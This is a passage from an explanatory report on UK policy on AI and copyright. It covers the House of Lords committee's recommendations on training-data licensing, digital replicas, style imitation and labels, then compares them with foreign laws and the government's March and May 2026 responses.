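The committee gave two foreign examples, Apertus and OLMo. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss model, have published its architecture, training code, weights, dataset details and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases the weights, code, checkpoints, data pipelines and evaluation tools for its OLMo family of models so that outsiders can examine the whole process.

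A rightsholder can learn much more about these models than about most commercial ones. For example, a photographer could search a published dataset for her picture's caption instead of guessing from a summary whether a developer used it. The committee was right to cite these models as evidence that developers can disclose their data and methods.

Apertus and OLMo are not examples of licensing-first development. Apertus's developers used crawled web pages and relied on an opt-out, which the committee considered unsuitable for British law. The Allen Institute trained OLMo on Dolma, a three-trillion-token dataset that includes a large amount of web text. The committee acknowledged in paragraph 132 that both sets of training data probably contain many copyright works, but argued that openness should make it easier for copyright owners to seek payment. That may be true, but an organisation that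 gives its model away has little revenue to pay them with.

A British version of Apertus would therefore conflict with the committee's own policy unless its developers licensed the protected text or left it out. The non-commercial research exception might cover some of the work at a university, but not a model built for companies to sell. Licensing would raise the problem of scale again, this time at public expense, and leaving out unlicensed text could make the model worse. The companies that Fairly Trained certifies for licensing their training data would have been closer examples of what the committee wanted, but the committee did not discuss whether their methods could produce a general-purpose national model.

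## Digital replicas, imitation of style and labels on AI output

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wanted to leave copyright law on AI training unchanged, but in paragraphs 72 to 84 of its report it asked the government for new rights over AI output that imitates a person's voice or style. An AI system can imitate a singer's voice or an illustrator's style without reproducing a substantial part of any song or picture, and copyright then gives the singer or illustrator little help.

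### A Cardiff band and its imitator

An act called Bleeding Verse, which makes rock music with AI, appeared online in the summer of 2025. MusicRadar's *It’s shocking, it’s disheartening, it’s insulting* reported that within about two months it had more Spotify listeners than Holding Absence, a Cardiff band it cited as an influence. The House of Lords committee took the case from a report by the Independent Society of Musicians, which said the project had cloned the band's vocal style and collected millions of streams, some from people who thought they were hearing Holding Absence.

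"Cloned" may overstate what anyone knows. Lucas Woodland, the band's singer, wrote that Bleeding Verse was "modelled off our music". He inferred this because Bleeding Verse named his band as an influence. He may well be right, but there appears to be no public evidence that anyone fed recordings of his voice into an AI system. A music generator asked for post-hardcore, the genre of both acts, could produce a voice like his and those of many other singers. British law would treat the two cases differently.

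Copyright protects the band's melodies, lyrics and recordings. If Bleeding Verse reused a substantial part of one of them, the owner could sue. But a voice is not a work, and copyright in a recording does not stop someone making a new recording that sounds similar. Woodland might not own the copyright anyway. Hayleigh Bosher told the committee that it often belongs to the photographer, the producer or whoever commissioned the work. The owner could complain about copying during training, but would face the same problem as Getty if the training took place abroad.

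Performers' rights, in Part II of the CDPA, give a singer some control over who records a performance and how the recording is exploited. They do not include a right of adaptation, as Andres Guadamuz pointed out, so a singer who has agreed to make a recording may struggle to stop someone from using it to clone his voice and generate songs he never performed.

The law of passing off prevents a business from presenting its goods as someone else's. Woodland would have to prove that his band, Holding Absence, had goodwill, a reputation that attracts customers, and that Bleeding Verse had misled the public and caused damage. Guadamuz thought the need for goodwill limited this claim to celebrities and well-known performers. A band with an established following might qualify, and evidence that listeners mistook one act for the other would help. But Bleeding Verse used its own name and described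 Holding Absence as an inspiration, which makes it hard to argue that its music was presented as theirs.

Data protection law covers recordings of an identifiable person. If a British company used Woodland's recordings to build a model of his voice, it would need a legal basis, and he could ask what data it held about him and object to its use. He would have much weaker grounds to object if the system had only learned to sing in his genre.

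Streaming services also have their own rules. In 2023, Spotify and other platforms removed a song that used cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd after Universal Music Group complained on copyright grounds, according to GBH's *AI generated music is here to stay* (2025). Spotify did not remove The Velvet Sundown, an AI band that was not pretending to be an existing artist and so broke no rule. Bleeding Verse falls between these cases. Few singers have a company as large as Universal to complain for them.

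### Replicas of a person and imitations of a style

Digital replicas and "in the style of" uses are different problems, but in paragraph 84 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked for protection against both as if one new framework could deal with them.

A judge can usually tell whether a video is a digital replica of someone by comparing it with the person. Creative and technology witnesses agreed that replicas were a serious problem. The ISM described performers' voices and faces being "captured once and reused indefinitely", and a 2024 report by CREATe documented voice actors losing commercial work to synthetic voices. Google disagreed with the creative industries about a copyright exception, but it too called unauthorised replicas one of the "most pressing concerns" in this area.

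A style, by contrast, is a way of working that many people can share. Guadamuz warned that protecting style through copyright would come close to "granting monopolies over artistic techniques and conventions". Bleeding Verse named Holding Absence and Dayseeker as influences. If one of those two bands owned their shared sound, it could demand payment from the other, and older bands that had influenced both could demand payment from them. Similarly, a reporter might need permission to open a story with a high street at dawn if another reporter had done it first.

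The committee's recommendation only partly answers this argument. It would give creators control over "the commercial exploitation of their identity" while safeguarding freedom of expression. That aim is workable for replicas, but applying it to style requires deciding when a way of working becomes part of someone's identity, and the committee gave no test for this. Its summary limits the proposal to "harmful" imitations of style, but paragraph 84 omits that word. Harm would not be a sufficient test either, because any competitor who offers similar work for less money harms the original creator, and the law normally allows that.

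A right that applied only to AI output would avoid much of the monopoly, since human artists could still borrow from each other. The reason for treating AI differently is scale. A person may need years to learn an illustrator's style and hours to draw each picture, while a generator can produce thousands of pictures in a day. But many artists now use AI tools, and a court would still have to decide how much resemblance to allow.

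Another possibility is to stop businesses from using a creator's name to sell imitations. An app could not then advertise pictures "in the style of" a living illustrator without her consent, but anyone could still use her colours and brushwork. This would protect her reputation without giving her ownership of a technique. However, an imitator who never mentioned her could still take her commissions, which is one of the harms that led the committee to propose new law. The committee did not choose between these approaches or suggest another, so ministers who accepted paragraph 84 would still have to decide what a law on style should prohibit.

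### Foreign bills and the performers' proposal

Ministers would have more foreign examples to draw on for digital replicas, since Denmark and the United States are both considering bills. Neither would help an illustrator whose style an AI generator had imitated.

#### Denmark

The Danish government wants to add two protections to its Copyright Act, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk in *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). The first would let anyone object if someone published a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without their consent. The second would let performers object to realistic imitations of their performances. An earlier draft, translated in *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), extends the first protection to foreign nationals. Woodland could therefore use it in Denmark, but only if the Bleeding Verse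 vocals were a realistic imitation of his own voice.

The protection would last for 50 years after the imitated person's death, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). People would enforce it mainly by reporting imitations to online platforms as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, which should be quicker and cheaper than suing. That Act does not apply in the UK, so a British version would need its own removal procedure.

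The general protection would not cover imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society. An imitation would lose this exemption if it was misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. For example, a comedian's fake speech by a prime minister would normally be lawful, but a convincing fake announcement by the prime minister that polling stations had closed might not be. Platforms would often have to make this judgement before any court did, and might remove satire that looked risky.

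The Danish plan is late. The government first intended the law to take effect on 31 March 2026 and then on 1 July. It introduced the bill on 8 October, after a broad political agreement in June 2025, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes it will take effect at the new year. Someone turned a picture of Stampe herself into a video without her consent.

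#### The United States

Many American states already let people control the commercial use of their name, image or voice. Bosher told the House of Lords committee that these laws typically focus on celebrities and advertising, so they give less help to ordinary people and to victims of non-commercial replicas. The NO FAKES (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) bill would create a federal right for everyone. It would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing an unauthorised replica of someone's voice or visual likeness (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026), and would require online platforms to remove unlicensed replicas (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

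Penalties could reach $750,000, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, an online summary of press coverage. The trade group NetChoice and the American Civil Liberties Union warned of a "heckler's veto", in which one person's complaint is enough to silence another's lawful speech. The fear is reasonable because a platform that risks a large penalty for keeping a video, and very little for deleting it, will tend to delete it when someone complains.

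The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, although three Republican members, including Ted Cruz, raised free-speech concerns, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that Cruz alone blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September. A Republican and a Democrat have introduced a version in the House of Representatives. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

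#### A right that performers cannot sell

The British Equity Collecting Society (BECS) told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the emerging American approach was a useful model. It wanted performers to be able to license their replica rights but not assign them (transfer them outright). The committee reported this proposal but did not adopt it.

The distinction matters because performers often have to assign their other rights to producers. If an actor could assign this right too, she might lose control of her face for a single fee. With a licence, she would keep the right and could charge again for another film. But a licence with no time limit could have almost the same effect as an assignment. According to Ground News, the American bill would limit replica licences to ten years.

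Alina Trapova did not want the law to treat protection from deepfakes as "a licensing opportunity or another stream of revenue". She thought the subject deserved legislation separate from copyright. Her concern fits a teenager whose classmates put her face in a humiliating video, since she wants the video removed, not a royalty. But a voice actor may be happy to license a replica of her voice, and she would lose work if the law let her refuse but not charge. One law could serve both people if it required consent and let those who wanted payment charge for it.

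BECS also asked for moral rights that audiovisual performers could not waive, preferably through ratification of the Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances. The treaty gives performers the right to be credited and to object to harmful distortions of their recorded performances. The UK signed it in 2013, and the House of Lords committee called for ratification in *At risk*, but the government was still considering its options in May 2025. Ratification would help actors whose recorded scenes had been altered more than those whose replicas appeared in entirely new scenes.

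#### Free speech and a wider personality right

Several witnesses wanted a personality right, which could cover a person's name and real photographs as well as digital replicas. A right that broad would raise greater problems for free speech than one limited to replicas. Academics cited by the committee warned that it could inhibit biographies and history and restrict news reporting. In London Freelance's *Lords demand respect for copyright*, a journalists' union branch gave the example of a politician photographed "emerging from a crack den at 3am" and said no law should let him suppress the picture by claiming a right in his image.

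The union branch thought carefully written exceptions could solve this, but it also thought the new right would make it more urgent to prevent lawsuits meant to intimidate critics. Even a publisher that would win such a case might be unable to afford the defence. A law limited to realistic digital imitations would avoid the problem with the politician's photograph, because it is genuine.

### What a label should cover

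Labels can let listeners know that a singer is not human, although they do not stop anyone from imitating a band. Anna Ganley of the Society of Authors told the committee that online shops sell AI-generated "copycat" books without saying how they were made, leaving readers "duped and disappointed".

In paragraphs 202 to 204, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called for visible labels on AI-generated content and doubted that voluntary schemes would be enough. It asked the government to consider a law requiring AI developers, service providers and online platforms to label wholly AI-generated content. The law would not prescribe a particular technology. Meta had warned that detailed rules risked "freezing in time" methods that were still developing, and Microsoft did not want requirements where the tools did not yet work.

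A duty to label only "wholly" AI-generated output would leave out a great deal. Bleeding Verse says it uses "AI-assisted instrumentation and vocals", according to The Music's *It's shocking, it's disheartening, it's insulting*. Al Bawaba's *Bleeding Verse* reports that people write the act's lyrics and AI generates the music. If so, the act that the committee used to illustrate the harm might not need a label under its proposed duty.

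If the labelling duty were extended to all AI-assisted work, it could cover a band that used AI to remove hiss from a recording, and if most new music carried the same label, listeners would learn little from it. Witnesses disagreed about how much use of AI should require a label. Sam Hofman, a commercial still-life photographer, suggested attaching a record of the human creative process to each file, much as a digital camera stores technical data with a photograph. The record could show how much a person had contributed, but someone would still have to decide how much was enough to avoid a label.

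Witnesses also disagreed about who should label AI output. The British Copyright Council wanted the duty to apply to anyone who makes it available to consumers. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers thought the duty should fall mainly on large platforms and AI providers. An AI provider can mark a song when generating it, but cannot control what happens to the file afterwards. The person who uploads the song knows how much of it is human work, but may want to hide this. The platform can show a label to every listener, but has to rely on the uploader, hidden marks such as watermarks, or detection software like Deezer's to know which songs to label. The committee's list of developers, service providers and platforms does not include uploaders.

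### Labelling rules in the EU and South Korea

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the output in a form that software can detect. People and businesses that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, although the disclosure can be less intrusive in plainly artistic, satirical or fictional works. The marking duty does not apply to systems that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user put in. This exemption is more useful for AI-assisted work than the committee's single word, because it depends on what the system did to the material.

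The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to add the machine-readable marks. The Commission was still working on a code of practice for marking and labelling in June 2026, according to its IP Helpdesk.

South Korea's law took effect in January 2026. According to the House of Lords committee, companies that provide AI services must tell users when AI has produced content. They can use a visible logo or text for content shown on their own service. For files that people download and share elsewhere, they can use either a disclosure that people can perceive or metadata. Allowing metadata alone is a weakness, because ordinary viewers do not see it and many platforms remove it. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so it is too early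 to tell from this law whether penalties improve compliance. The government has also announced plans to require labels on AI-generated advertising.

### Whether labels help

Ofcom's research gives some support to labels. Users found them especially valuable where synthetic content could do more harm, such as in politics. Ofcom also cited academic evidence that first impressions are hard to change, which suggests that labels should appear before or with the content rather than in a later correction.

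But 59% of users told Ofcom that they may not trust content with an AI label. They may be reading the label as a warning that the content is false, when it only states how the content was made. Google told the committee that AI-generated content is often not deceptive, and that people can also deceive without AI. For example, readers could distrust an accurate AI-made map of a flood because of its label, while a genuine photograph of a different flood with a false caption would need no label.

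Ofcom also warned of an "implied truth effect", in which people assume that unlabelled content is authentic. Wider labelling by honest companies could make a deepfake more credible once a fraudster has removed its label, because viewers would have learned to expect a label on anything artificial. The committee accepted that labels could not replace platforms' duties to limit misleading material, and asked the government to work with Ofcom on teaching users what they can and cannot infer from labels.

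The 59% figure measures what people said they might do, and its importance depends on the type of content. Distrust of an accurate map is harmful, but in music or fiction, human creators may want labels because some customers will then choose human work. A Swiss government study cited by the committee observed "a growing appreciation and premium for human-created content". A label could therefore work as intended on music but do harm on a news site, which is a reason to write separate rules for each, though the committee did not propose this.

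CREATe suggested giving more prominence to content with a verifiable origin and having platforms do more of the verification. A news photograph with a verified history would carry a mark of authenticity, and viewers would learn to treat an unmarked picture as unverified. This could reduce the implied truth effect, because a fraudster would have to forge a mark instead of removing one. The committee supported part of the idea when it asked regulators to consider incentives for services that promote authenticated content. CREATe's approach would disadvantage honest creators without the right tools, such as a photographer whose old pictures have lost their metadata, because viewers would trust their work no more than a fake.

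## March 2026: reactions and the government's own report

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report twelve days before the government's own report and economic assessment were due under the Data (Use and Access) Act. In paragraphs 70 and 71 the committee asked ministers to:

- State as soon as possible that commercial developers operating in the UK should obtain licences when they train generative models on copyright works.
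- Use the March publication to set out a timetable for reaching a decision, and any further evidence they needed.
- Publish a final decision within 12 months, with strong copyright protection and fair licensing as the default.

### Whether to wait

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, had both implied that they would not announce a position in March. Kendall told the committee that the government was having a "reset moment". Nandy said it could "make a mess" if it rushed and got the policy wrong, although she said ministers understood the urgency.

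A minority of witnesses agreed that reform should not be rushed. The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre saw a "real risk" that hasty reform would have unintended results, because generative AI was changing quickly. Alina Trapova urged policymakers to "slow down" and gather evidence.

Most of the others thought delay was already doing damage. Reema Selhi of DACS, the visual artists' society, said the society had approached makers of image generators about licences, and many had replied that they would wait for the outcome of the government's consultation. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association called the government "complicit in creating uncertainty". Meta also wanted "legal clarity and certainty", though it disagreed with rightsholders about what the law should be.

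The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that uncertainty had "stalled both licensing and investment". Selhi's account supports this for picture licensing, but the UK Government described the licensing market as a whole as still growing, so "stalled" is too strong for that market. The committee had less evidence that investment had stalled.

Kendall had told the committee that "not everybody will get everything" from a settlement. The committee used much the same point to argue for a deadline, saying that if no solution could satisfy everyone, ministers gained nothing by waiting for one. That is a good reason to act without agreement, but a weaker one to act before learning, for example, how the Court of Appeal rules in the Getty case or how American courts decide on fair use, which could change what a British exception would do.

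### Reactions to the committee's report

The British Copyright Council welcomed the committee's recommendations, many of which it had argued for in its evidence. The journalists' union branch that worried about a broad personality right was otherwise sympathetic, while techUK complained that the committee was reluctant to consider foreign examples.

techUK's complaint has more force against the committee's conclusions than against its inquiry. In its response to the government's consultation a year earlier, the Startup Coalition had said that developers would train on British work whether or not its owners opted out, and that the UK would merely miss the economic benefit. The same objection applies to a refusal to create any exception.

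### What the government decided on 18 March

The government's March report dealt mainly with the 2024–25 consultation and was not a reply to the committee, whose findings ministers promised to "carefully consider". Its central decision was that an exception with an opt-out "is no longer the government's preferred way forward". Ministers had been saying since September 2025 that they had no preferred option, so the report was new mainly in the reasons it gave.

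One reason was that both sides opposed the exception. Creators expected that many of them would be unable to opt out effectively, which would leave most of their work free to use. Several developers of large models expected opting out to become so easy that the exception would give them very little. The UK Government said it could not predict the effects because it did not know how many works owners would withhold.

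Ministers also published a fuller count of the consultation responses, which added emailed preferences to those from the online survey. Including these lowered support for requiring licences in all cases from 88% to 81% and raised support for leaving the law unchanged from 7% to 10%. Support for the opt-out exception stayed at 3%.

Ministers also shelved the other proposals for changing copyright law. They decided not to take forward a broad exception without an opt-out "at this time". They also decided not to extend UK copyright law to models trained abroad for now, because developers might withdraw those models from the UK. Fairhurst (2026) wrote in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* that the government had "essentially binned all of its options". In practice, this left the existing law (option 0), which ministers had said in 2024 could not continue.

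Law firms were also unimpressed. Addleshaw Goddard described the report as "essentially a pause and reset" and thought its account of the two sides' arguments more important than its conclusions. Simmons & Simmons titled its response *A masterclass in can-kicking*. Berry and Huang, of the law firm Linklaters, noted that the report ran to 125 pages and the economic assessment to 52. The charge of delay is fair in that the government set no date for a decision, but it did name some of the evidence it wanted, including new research on how creative businesses license work to AI companies and a study of how copyright affects British AI developers.

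#### A narrower exception

Ministers were still considering one kind of exception, which would allow copying for a particular purpose, such as scientific research or online safety. It could exclude systems whose output competes with the works they copied. A company might be able to train a model on medical papers to look for new drugs, but not to train a song generator on recordings. The exception would cover only lawfully accessed material, and the UK Government suggested stating explicitly that pirated copies do not qualify.

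The committee's main recommendation was that the government rule out "a new commercial text and data mining exception with an opt-out". That would still allow a research exception with no opt-out, but such an exception would conflict with paragraph 59, where the committee found no case for any new exception for AI training.

The government expected a focused exception to have little effect on the market for licensed datasets, especially those used to make competing works. That may be right for songs and novels, but it is more doubtful for academic publishing. The Publishers Association reported that UK academic publishers earned £335 million from commercial mining licences in 2021. The buyers are likely to include drug companies and other commercial researchers. Publishers would have to try to recover any lost income through higher subscription prices.

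A second idea, a broad exception paired with compulsory payment, had less support. The Indian government has consulted on a version in which developers could use any lawfully accessible work and would pay royalties once they commercialised their systems. Owners would be paid without developers having to find each one, but would lose the right to refuse. The UK government also thought it would be hard to set a rate that everyone considered fair.

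#### A statement of the law

The committee had asked for a public statement that developers should obtain licences. Ministers did not issue one in those terms, but they described the existing law more plainly than their predecessors had in 2024. The UK Government wrote that copying a work in the UK to develop an AI model "will require a licence" unless a specific exception applies. It also noted that the exceptions for temporary copies and non-commercial research apply only when their conditions are met.

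This is close to the committee's own reading of the CDPA. A newspaper could cite it against a developer that scraped its site from a server in the UK, but it would be of little use if the server was in the United States. The committee also wanted ministers to endorse licensing as the baseline for the UK market, but they did not go that far.

### What the government promised

#### Disclosure

More than 90% of respondents to the consultation's question on disclosure thought developers should reveal the sources of their training material. The government agreed that this could help copyright owners enforce their rights, and promised to work with industry and other experts on "best practice". It said the results would inform any future legislation. It would not, for now, create a regulator for AI and copyright or give the job to an existing one.

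Some respondents had proposed two levels of disclosure: a public account of the datasets, and a way for an owner to ask about a particular work. They compared the second to people's existing right to ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. Such a request resembles the confidential check the committee suggested, except that the owner would ask the developer directly. The government described the idea without adopting it. Its working group had met in late 2025 but failed to agree on how detailed disclosure should be.

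That failure is a bad sign for best practice, since talks on a voluntary code had already collapsed by 2024. Since then, other governments have begun to compel some disclosure. Besides the EU's rules, a Californian law in force since January 2026 requires generative AI developers to publish a summary of their datasets, including whether these contain copyright material. British copyright owners can read what developers publish under both laws. The UK Government counted on such "spillover" benefits, but owners will get only as much detail as the EU and California require.

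The government considered the UK's enforcement system effective, though it promised to look for barriers. The Intellectual Property Enterprise Court has a small claims track for copyright cases worth up to £10,000, in which people can appear without a lawyer and risk paying very little of the other side's costs. A photographer could easily use it against a company that put her picture on its website without permission, but it would not help her prove that a developer had trained a model on the picture.

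#### Control and licensing

Ministers also promised to help industry agree on good practice for crawlers and machine-readable permissions, and to keep the need for regulation under review. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, is working on a version of robots.txt that would let a site refuse a whole category of use, such as AI training, instead of naming every crawler. When the government published its report, the group had not agreed how to treat RAG, the use that matters most to news publishers.

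The government proposed "not to intervene" in licensing at this stage. Both industries had asked it to let them set the terms of deals, so this was less of a rebuff to creators than it might appear. The government also promised to keep the market under review and to continue with the Creative Content Exchange.

The UK Government acknowledged that individual creators had worse prospects than large companies. It cited reports that the publisher HarperCollins had asked authors for permission to license their books for AI training at $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. Several groups representing creators, however, said they had been unable to license work to AI companies at all. The government nevertheless did not propose the unwaivable right to payment that the committee wanted it to explore.

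Existing law also contains two tools that could help with large-scale licensing, where the committee's plan was weak. Under extended collective licensing, ministers can authorise a collecting body to license the works of owners who have not joined it, as long as those owners can opt out. Under the orphan works scheme, the government can license a work whose owner nobody can identify or trace. Together they could cover some of the untraceable material that makes web-scale licensing so difficult. However, no extended scheme currently operates in the UK, and the government said only that one "may be a useful element" if collective licensing for AI training became established.

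#### AI output

The government promised to explore good practice on labelling. Respondents broadly supported labels for wholly AI-generated content, but many wanted a lighter rule for work a person had made with help from AI. The Association of Photographers, for example, feared that a label on an edited photograph would lead people to think a machine had made the photograph.

Ministers went further on digital replicas, saying they would consider a new legal right over a person's likeness or voice. They accepted that existing law does not give most people meaningful control over either, and cited a documentary that used an AI copy of Stephen Fry's voice without his permission. The consultation had asked only initial questions, mostly about performers and commercial use, so ministers needed to do more work before choosing between a narrow right for performers and a general one. Their proposals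 did not include protection for artists against imitation of their style.

The UK Government's most definite proposal, which fell outside the committee's six main recommendations, was to abolish copyright in works generated by a computer without a human author. Since 1988, UK law has protected literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works of this kind for 50 years. The copyright belongs to whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for the work, which for a chatbot is usually the person who typed the prompt. The government found little evidence that anyone relied on this protection, and 78% of the online respondents who answered the question did not want to keep it.

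The change would have only a limited effect on AI music. If a system composed a melody with no human author, anyone could copy the melody, but copyright would still protect the recording, because recordings do not need human creativity to qualify. It would also protect lyrics written by a person. An act such as Bleeding Verse could therefore still stop others from copying its tracks.

### The economic assessment

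The committee had welcomed the forthcoming economic assessment as "an essential basis" for any decision on copyright. But the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option and did not identify a best one. The government said the evidence was changing too fast, and that it would produce a full assessment if it proposed legislation.

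Officials instead compared the options qualitatively, under two possible futures for the licensing market. In one, developers keep training abroad on publicly available work without paying. In the other, licensing spreads because foreign courts or governments require it, or because copyright owners get better at blocking crawlers. An option can have quite different effects in the two cases.

| Option | If unlicensed training abroad continues | If licensing spreads |
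|---|---|---|
| 0: no change | Little payment for work on the open web | Payment grows without a change in UK law |
| 1: licences in all cases | More payment, unless developers withhold models from the UK | Smaller effect, since developers already license more |
| 2: broad exception | Limited extra harm to creators; helps mainly developers who cannot train abroad | Larger loss of licence fees; the UK attracts more training |
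| 3: exception with opt-out | Little effect on training abroad; the rest depends on opt-outs | Could reduce licensing; a larger benefit to AI firms than if training abroad stayed free |

The second column shows why both industries may have exaggerated the stakes. If American law continues to allow free training, a British exception would take little from creators that they have not already lost, and give large developers little that they do not already have. If other countries start to require licences, the exception would become valuable to developers, but it would also harm creators most. A government deciding whether an exception is worthwhile therefore has reason to watch the American courts.

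According to the assessment, the AI sector could contribute between £20 billion and £90 billion in 2030, depending on whether it grows by 10% or 40% a year. That range is wider than any plausible effect of copyright reform. AI adoption across the economy could add £55 billion to £140 billion in the same year, an estimate that officials called highly uncertain. They did not say how much of either sum depended on copyright.

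#### How it bears on the committee's claims

The assessment updated the committee's figure for the creative industries, which contributed £146 billion in 2024. IT, software and computer services accounted for £62 billion of that, and the UK Government confirmed that this category includes much of the AI sector. The committee's comparison of the two sectors had therefore counted some of the same companies in both.

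The committee's claim that copyright is not "the primary constraint" on AI investment is fairly well supported. About a third of British AI start-ups in one survey were considering moving abroad, citing funding and larger markets more often than regulation. Only around 1% of businesses told the Office for National Statistics that copyright-related legal risks were preventing or delaying their adoption of AI. But officials judged that existing law "effectively prohibits" the training of large general-purpose models in the UK, and they knew of no leading model trained in a British data centre.

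The assessment also cited evidence that paying for data need not be prohibitively expensive. Worldwide revenue from selling AI training datasets was £2.2 billion in 2024, about 1% of total investment in AI. However, this comparison is a poor guide to the cost of a licensing-first system, because developers now take so much of their material without paying.

Officials examining the benefits of an exception found studies linking permissive copyright to more research spending and more AI patents, but acknowledged that these do not prove causation. They also cited a theoretical paper by Yang and Zhang, in which weaker copyright improves AI models while existing material is plentiful, then slows progress once developers need new work that creators no longer have enough reason to make. The paper supports the committee's concern about the long term, though a theoretical model cannot be used to predict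 when the slowdown would begin.

The assessment therefore strengthens the committee's argument that nobody had proved the case for an exception. It does not show that the committee's plan would work, because none of the four options matches it. Option 0 has no disclosure duty. Option 1 has one but also requires foreign-trained models to comply with UK copyright law, which was the source of the most serious economic risks officials identified. The committee wanted disclosure to apply to every model on the UK market without making foreign compliance with UK copyright a condition of sale.

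The closest evidence on the committee's plan covers only disclosure. In a survey commissioned by the CCIA, 83% of 500 people working in British AI expected a disclosure requirement to delay AI products in the UK. The UK Government pointed out that the CCIA's members largely supported a copyright exception, and that developers had not withdrawn their models from the EU over its disclosure rules. It thought high-level summaries were feasible but identifying every copyright work might not be. The committee had in mind a duty somewhere between the two, which was not assessed separately.

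### The two reports compared

Ministers shared many of the committee's aims. They disagreed with the committee most over whether to impose requirements, preferring to wait and see what industry, foreign regulators and the courts would do.

| Subject | What the committee asked for | What the government offered on 18 March |
|---|---|---|
| Exception with an opt-out | Rule it out | No longer preferred |
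| Other exceptions for AI training | None | Broad exception not pursued "at this time"; narrower ones under consideration |
| Final decision | Within 12 months, with a timetable in March | No date |
| Statement on licences | Tell developers to obtain them | A description of existing law |
| Disclosure of training data | Legal duty, enforced by a regulator | Best practice; no regulator for now |
| Technical standards | Support them, and legislate if necessary | Best practice; regulation under review |
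| Licensing | Help smaller owners and developers; explore an unwaivable right to payment | No intervention at this stage; continue the Creative Content Exchange |
| Digital replicas | New legal protection | Explore options, including a new right |
| Imitation of style | Protection from harmful AI output | No proposal |
| Labels | Consider a legal duty for wholly AI-generated content | Best practice |
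| UK-built models | Give them priority | No proposal |

The first and third rows matter most to the companies that had told DACS they would wait and see. An exception with an opt-out had become less likely, so they had somewhat more reason to negotiate. But ministers had not ruled it out or said when they would decide, so a company could keep waiting without missing any deadline.

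## The government's reply in May 2026 and what followed

The UK government published its *Government response to the Committee's report 'AI, copyright and the creative industries'* on 15 May 2026. Ministers committed to very little, though they refused very few of the committee's requests. Walker Morris' *Creative Industries under threat* observes that they offered consultations, taskforces and reviews rather than legislation.

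### The reply, recommendation by recommendation

The table draws on two legal summaries, Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* and SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). "Deferred" means ministers promised more work, or kept their options open, without agreeing to what the committee wanted.

| What the committee asked for | Outcome | What ministers replied |
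|---|---|---|
| Rule out an exception with an opt-out | Deferred | They have no preferred way forward, and did not rule it out |
| Rule out any reform that removes the incentive to license | Deferred | No reform "unless or until" they are confident it will meet their objectives |
| Make a final decision within 12 months | Rejected in effect | No date; they want more evidence first |
| Tell commercial developers to obtain licences | Partly accepted | Developers "must seek permission and acquire licences" unless an exception applies |
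| Create the conditions for a fair licensing market | Partly accepted | A working group on smaller creative organisations and the Creative Content Exchange, but no intervention in the market |
| Put large developers under a legal duty of disclosure | Deferred | A review that will include best practice; they will watch the EU's rules |
| Protect people against digital replicas | Partly accepted | A consultation in the summer |
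| Protect creators against harmful imitation of style | Not taken up | None of the promised work covers style |
| Support technical standards | Accepted | Work with experts on tools and standards led by the market |
| Consider a law on labels for wholly AI-generated content | Deferred | A taskforce on best practice, with an interim report in the autumn |
| Help users understand AI-generated content | Accepted | Work with Ofcom |
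| Give priority to UK-built models | No clear answer | Not among the reply's five main subjects |

Most of the reply repeats what ministers had said in March, including their position on exceptions, disclosure and the licensing market. According to SCL, the four pieces of new work (the replicas consultation, the labelling taskforce, the review of creators' control over their work and the working group) also date from 18 March. Slaughter and May thought the reply shed "a little more light" on priorities and timing.

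The government's statement on licences became firmer in May. In March it had written that copying a work in the UK to develop a model "will require a licence" unless a specific exception applied. In May it wrote that developers need permission "unless they can show" that an exception applies. This probably changes nothing in court, because a defendant who relies on an exception normally has to prove that it applies. But a newspaper negotiating with a developer can now quote ministers as saying that the developer has to justify unlicensed copying.

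Another change of wording suggests greater caution about reform. In its March report, the UK Government said it would not reform copyright "until we are confident" that the changes would meet its objectives. In May this became "unless or until", and in an August answer to a petition it became "unless", which no longer implies that reform will eventually come. Officials may have attached no importance to the difference, but it is consistent with Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*, which says the government has no current plans to amend copyright legislation.

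For rightsholders, no reform would be much better than an opt-out exception, but it would also mean no duty of disclosure. Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) reproduces Baroness Keeley's response. She welcomed the confirmation that ministers no longer preferred the opt-out, but said that best practice alone would not "promote licensing, drive compliance or enable robust enforcement", and called for a mandatory framework. She also asked ministers to rule out "a new commercial research exception", which they had kept open in March and which the committee's main recommendation had not mentioned.

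DECaDE, a university research centre, was more positive. Its *Government Response to Lords' Inquiry on AI and Copyright* (2026) welcomed the reply for reinforcing the importance of licensing, transparency and technical standards. Technical standards were one of the few subjects on which ministers gave the committee most of what it wanted.

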